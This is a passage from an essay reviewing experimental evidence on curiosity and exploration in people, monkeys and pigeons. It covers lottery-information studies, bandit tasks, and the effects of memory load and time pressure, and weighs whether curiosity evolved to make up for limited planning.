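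This suggests that the monkeys' brains treat information much as they treat water. But it can't show that the reward is inborn, because dopamine neurons also respond to things an animal has learned to associate with reward. The monkeys, for example, had to learn what the coloured targets meant.

People will pay for information of the same kind. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett, Bode and colleagues describe two experiments in which 80 participants in total played a long series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While participants waited for each result, five cards turned over one by one. They could choose a set that revealed the result or a set that revealed nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from a win. The researchers told participants that the results were already fixed.

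When the information was free, people chose it well over half the time. They chose it less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents, which lowered the lottery's average payout from 10 cents to 7.5. Across the first experiment, participants gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings.

The sums are small, and people could also buy useless information by occasional mistake. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared two models of the choices, both of which allowed for some inconsistency. In one, people cared only about money. The other added a dislike of staying uncertain, and it fitted 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better. It also did better when the researchers left out the trials with free information.

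In other experiments, people and animals have made larger sacrifices for information. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants accepted even strong pain in nearly half the trials to learn the result of an unimportant lottery early. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes pigeons that preferred an average of two food pellets to a guaranteed three if the smaller option came with a signal about the size of the reward. Outside the laboratory, a bird that learns early that a place has no food can usually leave, so a liking for such signals could still have helped its ancestors.

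These results are hard to explain as planned information-seeking. The participants in the lottery experiments had been told everything they needed to know, and it takes almost no planning to see that the information had no monetary value. So limited planning can't explain why they wanted the information at that moment. It could explain only why they have the taste at all, since a built-in taste, like the improved bird's, can persist after it stops being useful. But their ancestors' ignorance would explain an inherited taste just as well.

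The habit explanation fits the evidence somewhat better. A learned habit should start to fade as the information repeatedly proves useless, yet Bennett and colleagues found no significant change in people's interest in it over seven blocks of trials. But one session is short compared with a lifetime in which information has often been useful.

Part of the effect is probably a by-product of the reward system. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* (2023) reviews research that points to two motives for wanting useless information: a wish to settle uncertainty early and a wish to see signs of a good outcome. The experiment with pain supports both. Participants wanted the information more when the two possible winnings were further apart, which increases uncertainty, and when the average winnings were higher, which does not increase it.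 The model in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* reproduces the preferences of monkeys in a similar experiment by assuming that animals enjoy looking forward to a reward, and enjoy it more if the news of the reward is a surprise.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment can't identify the psychological mechanism behind the monkeys' preference for early cues, but they argue that the preference is a useful "feature" of learning rather than a harmful "bug". If a cue quickly reveals that a choice will bring a large drink, the brain can strengthen that choice at once instead of waiting for the water. This kind of learning depends on early cues, yet standard models of it give those cues no value, and some versions even avoid them. The proposal is close to the optimal reward framework, but the extra reward makes up for a limitation in learning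 rather than in planning.

Wanting to learn a lottery result early may also have little to do with the curiosity of a bird that visits neglected corridors. The inverse-recency bonus wouldn't produce a preference for the informative cards, because after a few rounds both sets would be equally familiar. These experiments show that people and monkeys want some information for its own sake, but do not establish that the same desire makes them explore.

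### More exploring when more choices remain

Experiments on exploration usually use bandit tasks, and they give much more support to planning. In Wilson, Geana and colleagues' (2014) *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, participants played many short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The computer chose the first four plays. In some games, participants saw one payout from one machine and three from the other, so estimates of the machines' averages had typical errors of 8 points for the first and about 4.6 for the second. Participants then had either one free choice or six.

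As in the earlier example with two arms, trying the less familiar machine is worth a sacrifice only if there are later choices to make. Wilson and colleagues found that people did choose it more often when they had six choices. Psychologists call this *directed exploration*. People's choices also became less predictable. This is called *random exploration*, and it can help because it leads people to try machines they would otherwise neglect.

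A fixed liking for the unknown would have had the same effect whether there was one choice left or six, so people were taking the future into account in some way. They need not have planned in detail, because a built-in reward could also shrink as time runs out, as the best formula in Alet and colleagues' program search did. But that reward would have to depend on how many choices remain, so it would be more than a simple taste for novelty.

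This experiment provides little evidence about terminal curiosity because of how researchers usually analyse it. They measure directed exploration as the *increase* in choices of the less familiar machine from games with one choice left to games with six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that using the one-choice games as a baseline controls for people's general liking or dislike of ambiguity. A person who always liked the unknown for its own sake would do so equally in both kinds of game, so the subtraction would remove this preference.

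Results that use this measure are therefore mostly about instrumental curiosity. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links directed exploration to how steeply people discount future rewards, which makes sense if they explore for the sake of later choices. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017) applied magnetic stimulation to an area at the front of the brain and concluded that this area plays a causal role in directed but not random exploration. Neither result shows whether people would explore if they had no later choices to make.

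### Exploring with a full memory or no time

If curiosity is a shortcut that takes little thought, people should rely on it more when they have less capacity to plan. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019), in *Should we control?*, tested this by occupying people's memory. Twenty-five students played games with three decks of cards, each with its own average number of points. The computer chose the first six cards. In half the games it took four from one deck, two from another and none from the third. The students then made between one and six choices of their own, without knowing in advance how many choices they would get.

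Before these choices, they had to memorise nine digits, and after each choice report which digit followed another in the list. The digits were always 1 to 9 in order on one day, and in a new random order for every game on another. The random order took up a lot of capacity, since the students took twice as long to choose a deck and got only about half the digits right.

These are their first free choices in games with an unseen deck:

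| Deck chosen | Easy digits | Hard digits |
|---|---|---|
| The one they had never seen | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| The better of the two they had seen | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| The worse of the two they had seen | 13.0% | 20.2% |

Directed exploration fell by more than a quarter. The students with hard digits seem to have fallen back on what they already knew rather than guessing more often. Guessing would have moved all three figures towards a third, but the share for the better of the familiar decks moved away from a third.

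Cogliati Dezza and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model in which a deck's appeal is

expected points − ω × (number of cards already seen)ᵍ.

The weight ω measures how much familiarity counts against a deck, and g sets how the effect grows with each card. When the digits were hard, ω fell, while the model's measure of randomness did not change significantly. The fall in ω is weak evidence when estimated from the first choice alone, because those estimates vary greatly between people, but it was clearer when the researchers included all the choices.

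Time pressure had much the same effect in a larger experiment. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play 40 rounds of 20 choices among four options. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked, and in others they had 400 milliseconds for each choice. The researchers estimated how much appeal an option gained from being uncertain:

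appeal = α × (expected points + β × uncertainty) + a bonus for repeating the last choice

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the person's estimate, as in the variance-based bonus. β was 0.26 with unlimited time and 0.16 with limited time. The weight α, which measures how closely people's choices follow both expected points and uncertainty, fell from 9.2 to 7.3. Based on these averages, time pressure reduced the influence of expected points (α) by about a fifth and the influence of uncertainty (α × β) by about half. It also raised the odds that people would repeat their last choice by 40 per cent.

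So people used repetition as a shortcut rather than curiosity. Wu and colleagues also found that people took longer to choose uncertain options, which one would not expect if novelty appealed to them immediately and saved them from thinking. Still, β stayed above zero when people had less than half a second to choose, so they remained somewhat drawn to the unknown.

Other findings suggest that exploring takes effort. Participants in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* generally chose to learn about the options they knew least. But when they were very uncertain about all the options, they went back to the better-known ones, which let them decide faster and learn just as well. Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, removed the usual conflict between exploring and earning.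 In one condition, people drew coloured shapes from two sources and earned a reward only for correctly answering a question about one of the sources at the end. Since the end could come at any time, the best strategy was always to draw from the source they were less sure of. Participants instead drew several times in a row from one source, then from the other, and only later turned to whichever was more uncertain.

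This experiment also resembles preparation for an unknown task, because people didn't know which colour they would have to find. As we would expect from Dubey and Griffiths's analysis, they gathered knowledge that had no value yet. But they didn't gather it in the most efficient order, perhaps because it is easier to learn about one thing at a time.

The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people and monkeys *more* eager to choose uncertain options. In *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks* (2018), people's eyes explored a scene just as much during mental subtraction as during easier mental addition. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that looking around is automatic. Moving one's eyes to something new may take less mental effort than deciding to use a turn on an unknown deck.

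### Does a built-in reward take effort to use?

A defender of the hypothesis can accept all of this and reply that an inborn reward may still take effort to act on. An exploration bonus spares an agent from planning over its future beliefs, but the agent still has to remember what it has tried and weigh novelty against other rewards. In the experiment with the decks, earlier results did not stay on the screen, so the students had to track the decks with the same memory they were using to hold the digits.

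The same experiment gives the reply some support. In some games the students had seen every deck twice, so none was new, and the hard digits still reduced their choices of the best-scoring deck from 72.5 to 63.3 per cent. If a memory load makes people worse at pursuing the points they are playing for, then a fall in exploring under load doesn't prove that exploring isn't rewarding in itself.

The bird simulations suggest something similar, since a novelty bonus did not help a bird that could not look ahead. Perhaps a slight memory load would leave directed exploration unchanged or even increase it, and only a heavy load would reduce it. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues used only a very easy and a very hard list of digits.

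I find the reply reasonable, but accepting it means giving up most of the idea that curiosity is a shortcut. If acting on curiosity requires free memory and time, then it takes less computation than full planning but isn't what people fall back on when they can't plan. The reply also needs its own test, or it could be used to explain any result. One test would be to display how many cards the student has seen from each deck. If the hard digits then no longer reduced directed exploration, the load had probably interfered with remembering what was new. If directed exploration fell as much as before, it would look more like something people plan.

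A better test would combine a memory load with the lottery experiment. Planning gives people no reason to want a lottery result they can't use, so any interest in it is either terminal curiosity or a by-product of anticipation. In the load experiments with decks and slot machines, the information was useful, so planning could also have led people to seek it. If people under load still paid as much for a useless result, that would suggest that terminal curiosity needs little capacity and that the load had affected only the planned part of exploring.

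*Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (2023) reports the nearest existing result, that people went on seeking useless information under stress, but stress isn't the same as a full memory. In *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, Singh, Dutt and Rao (2026) gave 60 adults a choice between a safe option, a risky one and paying for information, with or without trivia questions to occupy them. The trivia slowed people down and made them take fewer risks. A weak electric current over part of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in deliberate control, made them seek more information but also take more risks, so the effect wasn't specific to curiosity.

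Choices in bandit games may also be a poor measure of how curious someone is in everyday life. According to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025), people's exploration in such games is not linked to assessments of their personality. A few hundred choices among slot machines are a weak basis for inferring how people come to love travel or astronomy.

### Evidence about the origin

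None of these experiments directly tests why curiosity spread. Even if everything people do in bandit games turned out to be planned, their ancestors might still have gained a taste for novelty because they planned badly. That taste might show in infants, or in what people read, without affecting how people play those games. Likewise, an interest in useless information that was entirely inborn and unaffected by cognitive load could have spread for reasons unrelated to limited planning. Early cues might speed up learning, or animals that enjoyed good news might have happened to learn better.

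The experiments with monkeys and lotteries support the claim that some information is valued for its own sake, and infants' early exploration suggests that some curiosity is inborn. The load experiments count against the claim that people use curiosity as a shortcut in place of planning. The claim that curiosity evolved to make up for limited planning depends almost entirely on the simulations, which show that this could have happened.

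Evidence about the origin of curiosity would have to come from differences between species, or between populations that have long lived in different conditions. Researchers would need to measure how far ahead each species can plan. They would also need a measure of terminal curiosity that excludes planned exploring, such as how much food an animal will give up for a signal it can't use. If animals resemble the simulated birds, terminal curiosity should be strongest in species that plan moderately well, rather than in those that plan least.

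Even a clear result of this kind might not separate the effects of limited planning from those of ignorance. Sorg and colleagues could change how far ahead a bird planned without changing what it knew, but a species that plans further ahead probably also remembers more and understands its surroundings better. If such a species cared less about useless signals, any of these differences could be the reason.
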